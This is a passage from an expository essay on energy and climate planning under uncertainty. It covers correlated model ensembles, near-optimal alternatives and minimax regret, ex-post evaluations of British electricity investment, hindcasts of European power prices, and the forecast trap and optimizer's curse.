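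A standard way to estimate the error of an average is to divide the variance among the models by n. *Uncertain Climate Forecasts From Multimodel Ensembles* (2010) uses this method, but assumes that an adjustment has already dealt with dependence and that the average of all possible models would equal the true future climate. The method fails when the models share an error, because a shift common to all of them does not add to the variance among them. That variance then reflects only σ²(1 − ρ). Here are the results for σ = 20 and ρ = 0.5.

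| Models | Effective number | Real typical error of the average | Error estimated from the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 20.0 | – |
| 3 | 1.5 | 16.3 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 14.8 | 4.5 |
| 24 | 1.9 | 14.4 | 2.9 |

Going from three models to 24 barely improves the average but cuts the estimated error by almost two thirds, so the planner becomes more confident without being much more accurate.

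Underestimating the error of correlated models can lead a planner to build too little. Suppose the 24 models give the toy utility an average demand forecast of 100, with normally distributed errors. If the utility believes the estimated error of 2.9, it will build about 102 under the one-in-four rule. With the real error of 14.4, it should build about 110, and building 102 instead costs about 3 more on average. Using only one of the 24 models would not help, because its typical error is 20. When models are correlated, adding more helps little, but the few a planner already has are not adequate either, because they still contain the shared error.

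### How many climate models are there really?

Climate science has the best evidence on shared errors because many groups run the same experiments and can compare the results with observations. In *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, Pennell and Reichler (2010) studied 24 models from CMIP3, the third round of an international comparison project. They compared each model's simulation of 35 quantities, such as rainfall, cloud and wind, with observations, mostly from 1979 to 1999. The models' error maps were clearly similar, with correlations between pairs of models averaging about 20% to 60%, depending on the quantity.

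They then removed the error pattern shared by the models and estimated how many independent models the remaining errors were equivalent to. One method gave 9 and the other 7.5. With the shared error left in, the second method gave 3 to 4. Adding one more model to the 24 would have increased the information by 1% to 1.5%, compared with 4.2% if all the models had been independent.

Three to four may still be too high a count for a planner who wants to average the models. If every pair of models had the same correlation r, the second method would give a count of n / (1 + (n − 1)r²). It uses r² because it measures how varied the errors are. A count of three to four out of 24 then implies a correlation of about 0.5. At that correlation, averaging all 24 models reduces the error only as much as averaging about two independent ones.

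Shared origins explain some of the similarity. Removing six models that had close relatives in the ensemble raised the effective number of models by less than 10%, so Pennell and Reichler concluded that the similarities extend across all the models. Their study measures errors in simulating the present climate, and they only suspect that the similarity carries over to projections. Jewson and Hawkins (2009), in *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty*, reached a similar view and thought the range of possible future climates was presumably somewhat wider than the models' spread.

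These counts are old, but models still share components. *Developing Guidelines for working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP* (Katzenberger, Pérez-Carrasquilla et al., 2026) reports that CMIP now offers more than 84 models from at least 43 institutes. Models from the United States, Canada, Britain and Norway share one scheme for calculating how radiation passes through clouds, and the British and Norwegian models also share an ocean model. The review cites studies from 2008 to 2011 for the claim that there are fewer independent models than models in total, and notes that researchers have no generally accepted definition of independence. *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity* (Kuma et al., 2022) describes models that share code as clusters, which sample the possible ways of representing the climate unevenly.

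Adding related models can also shift the answer. *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature* (2021) estimated the probability of warming above 2 °C under moderate emissions as 0.72 with 13 selected models and 0.85 with all 24 available. The larger set included extra versions of the two models in which carbon dioxide had the strongest warming effect, so those two counted more than once. It also included several other models with a strong effect, so duplication may not explain the whole difference.

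Averaging is still worthwhile. RealClimate (2018), a blog by climate scientists, notes that the average of all the models generally matches observations better than any single model, but warns that a result common to the models might reflect a shared error rather than the real world. The formula is consistent with both points, because averaging improves accuracy up to a limit set by the shared error.

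Collections of scenarios can have a similar problem. *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles* (2026) describes the large sets of emissions scenarios behind many climate targets as unstructured and proposes weighting the scenarios. If one research group submits 50 similar scenarios and another submits two, a simple average mostly reflects the first group's assumptions.

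### Energy models that share an assumption

Energy planners rarely have 24 models, but they can check why a few models agree. Wiest and colleagues compared their results with three earlier studies of the Swiss transition. Switzerland phases out nuclear power in all four studies, but the three earlier ones had imposed the phase-out. The new model could build nuclear plants and never did, so only its results provide evidence that the phase-out saves money.

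The studies' results for wind power also differ for a simple reason. In the new model, Switzerland builds up to 4.6 gigawatts, about twice as much as in the others, because the model assumes that about twice as much is possible. In a variant of one of the earlier studies with a much higher limit, it builds about 13 gigawatts. The results all support building more wind power in Switzerland if possible.

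All four studies also rely on storing captured carbon dioxide abroad, although the infrastructure does not exist yet. Wiest and colleagues assumed a price of 100 francs a tonne and no limit on the amount in all 1,000 scenarios, about half of which end with mostly gas heating. When they changed their central scenario so that storage cost 150 francs a tonne, or so that exports could not exceed 12 million tonnes in 2050, gas boilers disappeared from homes by 2050. The 1,000 scenarios could not show this weakness because they all shared the same storage assumption, but two extra runs did.

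## Can near-optimal alternatives from one scenario replace many scenarios?

In the study of Swiss pathways, the average costs of keeping gas boilers and of switching early to heat pumps differed by less than 0.2%. This is typical of a *flat optimum*, where plans very different from the cheapest one cost only slightly more.

A flat optimum gives planners a reason to stop at one scenario. If they search that scenario for *near-optimal solutions*, whose cost lies within a chosen margin of the lowest, they learn which choices are open and can pick one that the public will accept. Keeping only the cheapest plan from each of twenty scenarios gives them no alternatives for any one future. Pedersen, Victoria and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling all alternative solutions for highly renewable energy systems*, call it naive to study a single optimum and want modellers to study the whole near-optimal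 set. Whether that set can also replace other scenarios depends on what the planner might have got wrong.

### Why very different plans cost almost the same

Suppose the toy utility expects a demand of 100 and can meet it with wind farms at a cost of 1 per unit or equally reliable solar farms at 1.02. The cheapest plan is 100 units of wind. An all-solar plan costs only 2% more, and the cost of any mix lies in between. If solar became 3% cheaper, the cheapest plan would switch from all wind to all solar. DeCarolis, Babaee and colleagues (2016) warn in *Energy Scenario Exploration with Modeling to Generate Alternatives* that the results of energy models may be just as sensitive to small changes.

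Real energy systems have many such substitutes. Lombardi, van Greevenbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Near-optimal energy planning strategies with modeling to generate alternatives*, compared six studies of European countries, the western United States and Europe as a whole. Accepting 2% more cost than the cheapest plan allowed wind capacity to change by up to 47% of that plan's total renewable capacity, and solar capacity by up to 68%. They say a single optimum may be enough to roughly estimate the total cost, but not to decide what to build.

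### Searching inside a margin

The method for finding near-optimal plans began in public planning. Brill (1979), in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning*, argued that models leave out important parts of a planning problem, so the best real plan may be inferior in the model. A plan is inferior if another plan does at least as well on every objective in the model and better on at least one. Brill therefore wanted planners to use models to generate alternatives and prompt ideas rather than to provide the answer.

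Suppose wind farms cause noise worth 0.05 per unit, which the model omits. With noise included, all wind costs 105 and all solar costs 102, so all solar is the better plan, although the model ranks it 2% behind. If the omitted effects are all harms, a planner can work out how far to search. The best plan overall can exceed the model's cheapest plan in modelled cost by at most the cheapest plan's omitted harm. If the gap were larger, the cheapest plan would be better overall. That harm is 5 here, so a search of all plans costing up to 5% more than the cheapest will include the best one.

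*Modelling to generate alternatives* (MGA) is a way to carry out this search. Let x be a plan, c its unit costs, and Ax ≤ b all the conditions it must satisfy, such as meeting demand in every hour. The planner first finds the lowest cost,

C* = minₓ c · x, subject to Ax ≤ b.

Next, the planner chooses a margin ε, say 5%, which defines the near-optimal set

N(ε) = {x : Ax ≤ b and c · x ≤ (1 + ε) C*}.

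Cost is now a limit instead of the goal, so the planner can optimise something else within the set:

minimise d · x, with x in N(ε).

The weights d determine the direction of the search. A weight of 1 on wind and 0 on everything else gives the plan with the least wind, and a weight of −1 gives the plan with the most. In the toy problem with a 2% margin, the least-wind plan is all solar.

Brill and two co-authors later proposed a version called hop-skip-jump, in which a technology's weight rises by 1 each time it appears in a plan. The next search therefore avoids the technologies that earlier plans used. The planner stops when the plans no longer change much. AEMO's variations on its three winning paths serve a similar purpose.

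DeCarolis and colleagues used the method because they thought conclusions from three scenarios were likely to mislead. They modelled US electricity and cars to 2050 with no climate policy, with a 40% cut in emissions and with an 80% cut. The cuts raised the cost by 0.4% and 1.9%. They then searched for alternatives to the 40% scenario that cost up to 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% more than the no-policy plan, running four searches at each level. With 1% or 2% of extra cost, the plans cut emissions by 40% to 75%. A planner who looked only at the three scenarios would have missed how cheaply the country could exceed the 40% target.

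But solar power appeared in only two of the 16 alternatives and never supplied more than 9% of electricity in 2050. When DeCarolis and colleagues directed a search at solar panels and plug-in cars, solar reached 18% at a margin of only 2%. They used a simplified data set and emphasized the method over these figures. Still, a few alternatives can leave out an important option, just as a few scenarios can leave out an important future. Elder and colleagues add that nobody can fully explore the near-optimal set of a large model, and that the set gives no measure of how good each plan is.

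### How much error in costs a margin can cover

DeCarolis and colleagues also see near-optimal plans as a way to allow for wrong costs, since a plan that is slightly too expensive today may be the cheapest if prices change. The size of error that a margin is sure to cover follows from the arithmetic. Suppose every true unit cost lies within a fraction δ of the model's figure. At the model's prices, the truly cheapest plan then costs at most

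(1 + δ) / (1 − δ)

times the lowest cost the model finds. At true prices it costs no more than the model's choice, and switching from one set of prices to the other can change either plan's cost by at most δ. With errors of 2.4% the ratio is 1.05, so a 5% margin is certain to contain the best plan. With errors of 20%, the margin would have to be 50%.

This is the worst case, in which the model underestimates the costs of the plan it selects and overestimates those of the better plan. To find out how much a smaller margin covers in practice, the planner has to vary the costs and repeat the search. *Streamlining Energy Transition Scenarios to Key Policy Decisions*, a 2023 paper on simplifying large sets of energy plans, describes sampling uncertain inputs and searching near the optimum as two ways to generate plans, and says modellers could combine them.

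Neumann and Brown (2023), in *Broad ranges of investment configurations for renewable power systems*, combined near-optimal alternatives with many cost scenarios for a fully renewable European electricity system. They varied the costs of onshore wind, offshore wind, solar, batteries and hydrogen storage over ranges published for 2050 by the Danish Energy Agency. The range extends about 20% either side of its midpoint for onshore wind and about 60% for batteries. According to the 2021 version of their paper, they drew 500 sets of costs and solved 101 optimisation problems for each. One found the cheapest plan, 70 minimised or maximised one of seven parts of the system at five margins from 1% to 8% above the lowest cost, and 30 explored pairs of technologies. They also ran 15 of the cost sets on a more detailed model to correct the results.

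| Part of the system | Cheapest plans across the sampled costs | Plans within 8% of the cheapest |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 350 to 950 gigawatts | 100 to 1,000 gigawatts, for 90% of the cost sets |
| Wind | 600 to 1,100 gigawatts | Rarely below 600 gigawatts |
| Transmission grid | About twice today's | From 1.3 to 3 times today's |
| Hydrogen storage | In every plan | Unnecessary for a quarter of the cost sets |

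A planner who ran all the cost scenarios but kept only the cheapest plan for each would conclude that Europe has to double its grid and build hydrogen storage. The near-optimal plans contradict both conclusions, although they support the need for about 600 gigawatts of wind. For these choices, a margin reveals more than hundreds of scenarios with one optimum each. (The need to double the grid looked so certain partly because Neumann and Brown did not vary the cost of power lines.)

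Varying the costs was still useful, because Europe can do without hydrogen storage only if batteries are exceptionally cheap. A search using only central costs would probably have made hydrogen storage look essential.

The ranges in the table also overstate the planner's freedom. Europe could build as little as 100 gigawatts of solar or about 600 gigawatts of wind, but a system with less than 200 gigawatts of solar and less than 600 gigawatts of wind is unlikely to stay even within 6% of the lowest cost.

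### Alternatives that share the same future

An error in a cost assumption changes c, which appears only in the condition that the margin loosens. Demand and weather enter through A and b, and every alternative must satisfy the conditions containing them using the scenario's values. The margin therefore doesn't test whether those values are right.

In the toy problem, the 2% margin lets the utility build anything from all wind to all solar, but the scenario's demand almost fixes total capacity. It must lie between about 99.3 and 102, because building more breaks the cost limit and building less causes expensive shortages. If demand turns out to be 140, even the largest of these plans is 38 units short and costs 254, while the best plan for that demand costs 140.

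The same thing happens with weather. Neumann and Brown used the weather of 2013, which was average for wind and sun. A plan optimised for one year can run short of power in another, for example during a long period with little wind. *Robust Capacity Expansion Modelling for Renewable Energy Systems* (2025) presents a method that tests a plan for Germany based on a single weather year against other years and adjusts it whenever supply falls short. Avoiding all shortages over 40 years raised the annual cost by 1.6% to 2.9%.

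An extra cost this small fits within the usual margins, so the near-optimal set for a single year may well contain a plan that works in all 40. But the planner can't identify it from that year's weather alone and has to test the candidates on other years, which means using more scenarios.

### Overlapping the near-optimal sets

If the planner computes a near-optimal set for each scenario, the plans that belong to all of them are acceptable whichever scenario comes about. With S scenarios, this overlap is

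R(ε) = N₁(ε) ∩ N₂(ε) ∩ … ∩ N_S(ε).

The sets here contain only investments, because the operator can run the system differently in each scenario. A plan belongs to the overlap if, in every scenario, its regret is at most ε percent of that scenario's lowest cost. The smallest ε at which the overlap contains a plan is therefore the smallest possible worst-case percentage regret.

For the toy utility with a shortage cost of 4, using wind only, the near-optimal capacities are as follows.

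| Margin | Demand of 60 | Demand of 100 | Demand of 140 | In all three sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59–63 | 98–105 | 138–147 | None |
| 25% | 55–75 | 92–125 | 128–175 | None |
| 75% | 45–105 | 75–175 | 105–245 | 105 only |
| 100% | 40–120 | 67–200 | 93–280 | 93–120 |

No plan is within 5% of the best in even two of the scenarios. The utility has to accept a margin of 75% before a single plan, building 105, is good enough in all three. (Minimax regret in absolute terms gave 120. In percentage terms, the same shortfall matters less when demand is high, because the best plan then costs more.) When no plan is near-optimal in every scenario, the planner learns that the scenarios require different plans and that protection, or the ability to adapt, will be expensive.

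The sets overlap more readily when the scenarios differ only in weather. In *Intersecting near-optimal spaces*, Grochowicz, van Greevenbroek and colleagues (2022) intersected the near-optimal sets of the European power system for 41 weather years, 1980 to 2020. Optimising for all 41 years at once was at the limit of what their computers could do, so they mapped each year separately and in parallel. They described each plan only by its total investment in transmission lines, solar, onshore wind, offshore wind and gas turbines.

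They then chose the plan in the overlap that was as far as possible from every edge, so that modest changes to the investments would still leave it near-optimal in every year. A simulation of the four decades confirmed that the plans from the overlap worked. These plans had more onshore wind and solar than the cheapest plan for the whole period and emitted less than half as much carbon dioxide.

The simulation was a necessary check because the same total capacity can be near-optimal in two scenarios even if no single plan is near-optimal in both. Suppose 50 gigawatts of wind is near-optimal in both a calm year and a windy one, but only if the turbines are in the north in the calm year and in the south in the windy year. There may then be no single layout that works in both years.

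The overlap is also only as trustworthy as the choice of scenarios. *Trading off regional and overall energy system design flexibility* (van Greevenbroek, Grochowicz and colleagues, 2023) used 12 scenarios for a European energy system with net-zero emissions, combining three weather years with different assumptions about wind and solar costs and the land available for solar farms. At a 5% margin, every plan in the overlap needed at least €165.8 billion a year of investment in wind. Without the scenarios in which land for solar was scarce, that minimum fell to €26.1 billion. A planner who ran only the scenarios with plenty of land would have badly underestimated the need for wind, however thoroughly they searched for alternatives.

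### Seven price futures for one German factory site

In *Exploring Low-Regret Energy System Transition Pathways with Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, Schricker, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) studied an industrial site in Germany that needs electricity, steam, heating and cooling from 2025 to 2045. They used seven scenarios for the prices of electricity, natural gas, hydrogen and carbon permits. They found the cheapest plan for each scenario, as if its prices were known in advance, and compared these plans with a single plan that minimizes the worst-case regret across all seven scenarios.

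That minimax-regret plan had a worst-case regret of 2.2%, compared with 6.1% to 30.9% for the seven plans made for a single future. Gas stays cheaper than hydrogen in five of the scenarios, and the plans for those never connect the site to the hydrogen grid. In the other two, rising carbon prices make hydrogen the cheaper fuel by 2045, and the plans give up the gas connection. A plan's regret averaged 3.2% in scenarios that favour the same fuel as its own scenario and 10.4% in scenarios that favour the other fuel. The plan made for the cheapest gas did worst, with a regret of 30.9% in the scenario with the most expensive gas.

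The minimax-regret plan is the only one with both a gas and a hydrogen connection. The site buys boilers in 2030 that can burn either fuel, runs them on gas, and connects to the hydrogen grid in 2040. This plan is not optimal in any scenario, because a company that knew the prices would not pay for two connections. But it costs at most 2.2% more than the cheapest plan in each of the seven scenarios, so a thorough search with a 5% margin in any one of them would find it. Someone who looked only at the scenario with the cheapest gas would still have no reason to choose it over the other plans the search found.

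Schricker and colleagues also mapped the alternatives around this plan. They required every plan in the search to stay within a tolerated regret in all seven scenarios at once. This avoids a problem with overlapping seven separate sets, where totals can agree while layouts differ. They did this for 14 technology groups in each five-year step, with tolerances of 2.5%, 3.5%, 5% and 10%. No plan could meet a tolerance of 2%, because the smallest possible worst-case regret is 2.2%.

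The first small increases in tolerance widened the range of options the most. On average, the ranges of possible capacity were about 30% as wide at a tolerance of 2.5% as at 10%, and about 60% as wide at 3.5%. At 2.5%, all the plans included contracts for a large share of the available renewable power in 2025, and from 2030 they also included on-site renewables, heat storage, and electric heating and cooling. At 10%, the site could do without its own renewables or electric heating and cooling in 2030, so what counts as essential depends on the tolerance.

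Much of the extra width in the ranges is surplus capacity that the company could afford to build but would hardly use at the prices in the seven scenarios. This includes almost all the on-site hydrogen production. Fixing one decision also restricted the others, typically leaving them about three quarters of their ranges at a tolerance of 2.5% and 96% at 10%.

Finding the minimax-regret plan takes eight optimisations, one for each of the seven scenarios and one for all of them together. Mapping the alternatives took about 16,000 optimisations for each tolerance, averaging 33 minutes each. Each of these runs included all the scenarios, so it needed more computing than a run with one scenario. A company with little computing time could still find the minimax-regret plan and skip the map.

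The results hold only for these seven scenarios. Adding a scenario can shrink the set of acceptable plans but never enlarge it. Some of the seven did not affect its shape, and Schricker and colleagues suggest dropping these to make each optimisation smaller. The model also fixes all investments in advance, so it probably overstates the cost of protection for a company that can revise its plans as prices become known.

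### Where to spend the model runs

Planners usually choose a margin between 2% and 20%. Lombardi and colleagues consider the evidence for this range thin because it comes mainly from Britain's past electricity investments and a few pilot studies with stakeholders. Schricker and colleagues suggest computing the alternatives at several margins and letting the planner weigh the extra freedom against the extra cost. A margin meant to cover omitted objectives should depend on how much those objectives are worth, and one meant to cover cost errors should depend on how wrong the costs might be. If demand might turn out 40% higher, or a fuel might become unaffordable, planners should add a scenario instead of widening the margin.

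If a model's cheapest plan includes a technology, Lombardi and colleagues recommend minimising that technology within the cost margin before calling it essential. This takes one extra run, so even a planner with little computing time can do it. Repeating the run in a contrasting scenario would show whether the answer depends on the future, as the need for wind depended on whether land for solar was scarce.

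A fuller search takes 15 runs per scenario, one to find the cheapest plan and 14 to minimise and maximise each of seven groups of technology, so a planner who can do 30 runs could search two contrasting scenarios. Using all 30 runs to find the cheapest plan for each of 30 scenarios could make hydrogen storage look unavoidable when it is not, and using them to find 30 alternatives for one scenario would make every alternative depend on the same demand and weather. With two searches, the planner can look for a plan that falls within both sets of ranges and then test it in both scenarios. The test is needed because the ranges can overlap even if no single plan works in both.

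## Have the choices that models called optimal turned out best?

The cost margins that planners allow in near-optimal searches are based partly on a study of Britain's power system, which found that the country paid well above the lowest cost a model could find afterwards. Critics of optimisation cite such gaps, but their argument often mixes three claims: that the real world does not follow the model's optimum, that plans based on the forecasts of their day do badly in the future that actually occurs, and that the model with the best forecasts does not lead to the best decisions. Any of these can be true while the others are false, and the evidence for them differs a lot.

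### What Britain built and what a model would have built

An *ex-post evaluation* assesses a model or plan by comparing it with what happened. *Does cost optimization approximate the real-world energy transition?* (Trutnevyte, 2016) did this for a cost-minimising model of British electricity from 1990 to 2014.

The model, D-EXPANSE, works in five-year steps and chooses power stations, storage and imports to minimise the total discounted cost of meeting demand over the whole period. Trutnevyte gave it the actual demand, fuel prices and building costs, as far as records allowed, so that bad forecasts could not explain a mismatch. Trutnevyte then used the same method to calculate the cost of the power stations Britain really built, and compared the two totals.

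Up to 2004, the real path cost 5% more than the cheapest one. By 2014 it had cost 16% more at a discount rate of 3.5%, and 12% more at 8%. Because the records are imperfect, Trutnevyte repeated the comparison 500 times at each rate, randomly varying costs, demand and technical data. The gap by 2014 was then 13% to 23% at the 3.5% rate and 9% to 17% at the 8% rate, so errors in these inputs cannot explain it.

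Much of the gap comes from the "dash for gas" of the early 1990s, when British companies rushed to build gas-fired power stations. The model builds fewer of them and more coal and nuclear plants because its inputs include the rise in gas prices after 2000, which no investor knew was coming. The model also leaves out the motives of the regional electricity companies, which wanted to weaken the large generators, and of the regulator, which wanted new competitors. The regulator let the regional companies pass the cost of gas power on to their customers, despite evidence that the new stations could cost more than the ones they replaced.

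Public doubts and the industry's debts delayed nuclear power. The government approved the Sizewell B reactor in 1986, but it did not start operating until 1994. The model's solution adds no new plants in the last years of the period, because its inputs include the fall in demand after the 2008 crisis. But Britain kept adding wind farms for climate reasons that the model leaves out.

Trutnevyte concluded that modellers should study near-optimal plans too. Among 500 plans that cost up to 23% more than the cheapest, the capacity of coal, gas, oil, nuclear or imports could differ by 10 to 40 gigawatts. When Trutnevyte also varied the inputs, the near-optimal plans covered a range of costs that included Britain's real path, while the cheapest plans did not. This is partly because Trutnevyte set the 23% limit at the largest gap found between the real cost and the optimum, which nobody planning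 in 1990 could have known. Trutnevyte also warns that only luck would make any single plan match the real one, and recommends using the whole set to find limits, such as the least and the most of a technology that a country might build.

### What the gap leaves open

By the model's accounting, Britain would have paid about 14% less (1 − 1/1.16) if it had followed the model's path. But nobody could have followed that path, because finding it required knowing in 1990 what gas would cost in 2010. The model also left out the value of cleaner air and of competition between suppliers. If those were worth more to the British public than the extra cost, the real path was the better one.

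The study prices the plan Britain carried out and the plan that is cheapest in hindsight. It does not price the plan a model would have recommended in 1990, given the costs and demand expected at the time. Suppose the toy utility, with a shortage cost of 4, ends up with a demand of 140. The best capacity in hindsight is 140, at a cost of 140. After a political compromise, the utility built 120 and paid 200, or 43% more. If its model had forecast a demand of 130, following the model would have cost 170, less than the compromise. If the forecast had been 100, following it would have cost 260, more than the compromise. The 43% gap is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether the utility should have followed its model.

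Trutnevyte suggests repeating the study with the costs that people expected at the time and with a model that cannot see ahead. This would estimate the cost of the plan that a model would have recommended then, which the study lacks. Trutnevyte also doubts that the result applies to countries with other kinds of electricity market, since Britain was privatising its industry in those years. *Historic data of the national electricity system transitions in Europe in 1990–2019*, by Jaxa-Rozen, Wen and Trutnevyte, provides data for checking this, including plant data, fuel prices and daily load curves.

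Actual operation can come close to the optimum when one operator has one bill to minimise. *Community-Centric Multi-Criteria Assessment Framework for Energy Transition* (2025) examines a community that runs on a diesel generator, solar panels and a battery. With each day's demand and sunshine known in advance, optimised operation would have cost about $4,000 (4%) less than actual operation over 2023. This is a much easier case than 25 years of investment by rival companies.

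### Europe's electricity prices in the energy crisis

A projection can be wrong because the model is wrong or because its inputs were wrong. *Long-term electricity market agent based model validation using genetic algorithm based optimization* (2020) describes a proposal by Koomey and colleagues to distinguish these causes by rerunning the model with the inputs that actually occurred. Modellers call such a rerun of a past period a *hindcast*.

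Karkossa, Saretta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Optimal Dispatch Models Recreate Reality?*, compared modelled electricity prices with real ones for 2020 to 2024, when the pandemic and then Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted Europe's fuel markets. Their model covers 35 countries and chooses which power stations to run each hour at the lowest total cost. They measured its error as the difference between the modelled and real price, divided by the average of the two, so a modelled price of 50 against a real price of 100 is an error of 67%.

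| Fuel and carbon prices in the model | How far ahead the model sees | Average error, 2020–2024 | Error in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed for all five years | The whole year | 53.5% | 96.7% |
| As they actually were | The whole year | 21.3% | 22.6% |
| As they actually were | Two weeks | 20.8% | – |

Using actual fuel prices removed about three fifths of the error over the five years and more than three quarters of the error in 2022. The fixed-price row is the relevant one for a planner, because nobody in 2019 could have known the gas prices of 2022.

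Shortening the model's foresight to two weeks improved the result by only half a percentage point. That figure should be treated with caution because a rule in the model required reservoirs to end every two-week window as full as they began it. In Norway, this rule produced artificial shortages of up to 25% of demand, and Karkossa and colleagues had to replace the affected prices.

Some of the remaining error comes from politics. The model simulated a price of about €600 per megawatt-hour in Spain in August 2022, which never occurred because Spain and Portugal had capped the price of gas for power stations from June. In most countries, power stations in the model also burned less gas and more coal in 2022 than they did in reality, and Karkossa and colleagues say some companies may have used their market power.

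This hindcast tests how well cost minimisation describes how existing power stations are run. The model doesn't decide what to build, so its results are little help in judging investment plans. A good fit to the past is also weaker evidence about 2040 than it seems, because models usually assume that the process they describe stays the same over time. Huntington (2021), in *Model Evaluation for Policy Insights*, lists this among the common misuses of models.

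Huntington recommends retrospective tests where possible, but sees models mainly as tools for learning. In the 1970s the US government built a large energy model, the Project Independence Evaluation System, to explore how the country could become fully independent of foreign oil. The staff soon learned that the goal was unrealistic. The model was useful for policy, whether or not it could predict the price of oil, because the government used it to organise its data and its discussions about diversifying supplies.

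### Few plans have met the future they were made for

Checking whether a plan turned out best requires knowing what the model recommended at the time, what the alternatives were, and what each would have cost under the conditions that followed. Few such tests have been published for power systems. In 2016, Trutnevyte knew of only one earlier study that reconstructed the past in enough detail to separate the reasons for a mismatch.

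Researchers more often score projections than plans. In a thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, Russo (2026) compared the International Energy Agency's 2010 outlook with what happened up to 2024 and found that it had systematically underestimated renewable power. Plans based on that outlook therefore probably contained too little wind and solar, but the comparison does not show how much those plans lost. Other tests do not involve history. For example, the developers of one widely used open-source model checked it against an older model on an invented energy system called UTOPIA.

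Real weather provides only a partial test, because the plans tested on it were for a future power system with assumed demand. *Robust capacity expansion modeling for renewable energy systems* (Kebrich, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the German weather study, reports that some plans made for a single year at times fell short by close to half of demand when tested on other years' weather. The other plans scored so far, such as those for the German factory site that Schricker and colleagues studied, were tested only on futures that the modellers had written themselves, which cannot include a surprise that none of them imagined.

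Even a perfect record of one plan would prove little, because a single outcome can't separate bad planning from bad luck. For the toy utility with three equally likely demands, building 140 is better on average than building 100, but it is cheaper only if demand turns out to be 140. In the other two cases, a later review would find that building 140 had cost 40 more.

Reviewers therefore need many similar decisions. Energy planners make few, but fishery managers set catch limits every year and investors can change their portfolios every month. The best evidence on whether better forecasts and optimisation lead to better decisions comes from fisheries and investing.

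### The forecast trap

In *The Forecast Trap*, Boettiger (2022) asked whether a fishery manager who picks the model with the best forecasts will also get the best results. Because the fisheries were simulated, the same fishery could be run under different managers, and the true rules of fish population growth were known.

In the simpler of two examples, a manager measures a fish stock each year and sets a limit on the catch. The manager has two candidate models of how the stock grows and never sees the true model. For each candidate, an algorithm called stochastic dynamic programming works through the possible sequences of stocks and catches to find the rule that would earn the most over the long run if that candidate were right. Each candidate also forecasts the next year's stock, with a range of uncertainty, before the simulation produces it.

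Boettiger scored the forecasts with a *proper scoring rule*, under which no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities. The models forecast years they had not seen, so fitting old data too closely could not improve their scores. Over 100 simulated runs of 100 years each, model 2 forecast far better than model 1, both with and without fishing. Yet a manager who followed model 2 had fewer fish in the sea and substantially lower earnings than one who followed model 1.

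William Reed showed in 1979 that the manager should catch all the stock above one particular size each year, and nothing when the stock is below it. If future catches count as much as present ones and random variation is small, this is the size at which the stock grows fastest, so the best catch rule depends only on where the growth curve peaks. Model 1's curve was far from the true one, but its catch rule was almost identical to the true best rule because the curve peaked at the right stock size. Model 2's curve was close to the true one nearly everywhere but peaked at too small a stock.

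An invented fishery with easier numbers shows how this traps the manager.

| Stock left after fishing | True growth in a year | Growth according to model 1 | Growth according to model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 8 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 12 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

Model 1 is less accurate than model 2, with an average error of 2.2 against 0.7, but it leads to a better result. A manager who trusts model 2 leaves 6 in the sea and catches 5 a year, while one who trusts model 1 leaves 8 and catches 6, which is 20% more fish every year from a larger stock. The manager who follows model 2 sees no sign of error, because the stock grows by 5 as expected. The manager who follows model 1 expects growth of 3 and gets 6, and so has good reason to drop the model even though it leads to the larger catch.

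### When learning makes things worse

Managers who update their beliefs as data come in can still settle on a wrong model. Suppose growth in the invented fishery varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, and the manager starts out 99% sure of model 1 and so leaves a stock of 8, where growth averages 6. Model 1 predicted 3 and model 2 predicted 4.5, so growth of 6 is about 29 times as likely under model 2. After two such years the manager is 90% sure of model 2 and fishes the stock down to 6, where growth matches model 2's forecasts on average.

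Boettiger ran this experiment with the original two models and the same starting belief of 99%, and the manager's belief switched to model 2 after one year. The *value of information*, which is the gain from deciding with new information instead of without it, was therefore negative. Boettiger put the loss at 58% relative to using model 1 alone. With 42 candidate models covering a wide range of growth curves, the loss was still 32%. In both cases, a manager who kept the original beliefs did better than one who updated them.

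The other example is closer to real fisheries. A manager wants to protect cormorants and earn money from striped bass and from the herring that the bass and cormorants eat. The simulation contains three competing kinds of herring, but the manager can count only the bass and the cormorants, and must choose one fixed level of fishing for the whole period. The cormorants get half the weight in the objective, and the two harvests share the rest.

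Model A treats the herring as one species but gets the food web right. Model B also treats them as one species, leaves out the link between bass and herring, and oversimplifies the link between cormorants and herring. Under model A's recommendation, the populations declined steadily, as forecast, and the manager achieved 38% of the best possible result. Model B's forecasts were too optimistic about bass and too pessimistic about cormorants, but its recommendation was almost as good as the best possible.

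These examples prove that the trap can occur, but not that it is common. Boettiger expects it more often where systems are complex, partly hidden and hard to adjust, which describes a power grid at least as well as a fishery. In the one-species case, a flexible statistical model with enough data would have found the true curve and avoided the trap. The comparison also favors the manager who ignores data, since nobody would have a good reason to start out 99% sure of a model that forecasts as badly as model 1. Boettiger's result is therefore a reason not to discard models based on forecast scores alone, though it doesn't justify preferring models that forecast badly.

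A manager can escape by trying something that isn't optimal under any of the models. In the invented fishery, letting the stock grow from 6 to 8 means giving up 2 units of catch once. The manager would then see growth of 6 instead of the 4.5 that model 2 predicts, and the extra catch of 1 a year would make up for the lost catch in two years. But model 2 predicts a loss of 2 units and then another 0.5 every year, so a manager who believes only model 2 won't try it. Boettiger adds that such trials are not always a good idea. Minimising regret instead of maximising expected value doesn't help if the manager still selects models only by their forecasts.

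### The optimizer's curse

The forecast trap does not depend on chance. Another error does, and it affects anyone who compares estimates and picks the highest. Suppose a utility compares three plans that would each save exactly 100. It doesn't know this, and its estimates miss by random amounts with a standard deviation of 20. The estimates are right on average, but the utility will choose whichever plan has the luckiest estimate. The expected value of the largest of three independent standard normal errors is

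3 / (2√π) ≈ 0.85,

so the chosen plan will look as if it saves 117 on average and will actually save 100. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the *optimizer's curse* in a 2006 paper of that name. The disappointment grows with the number of plans.

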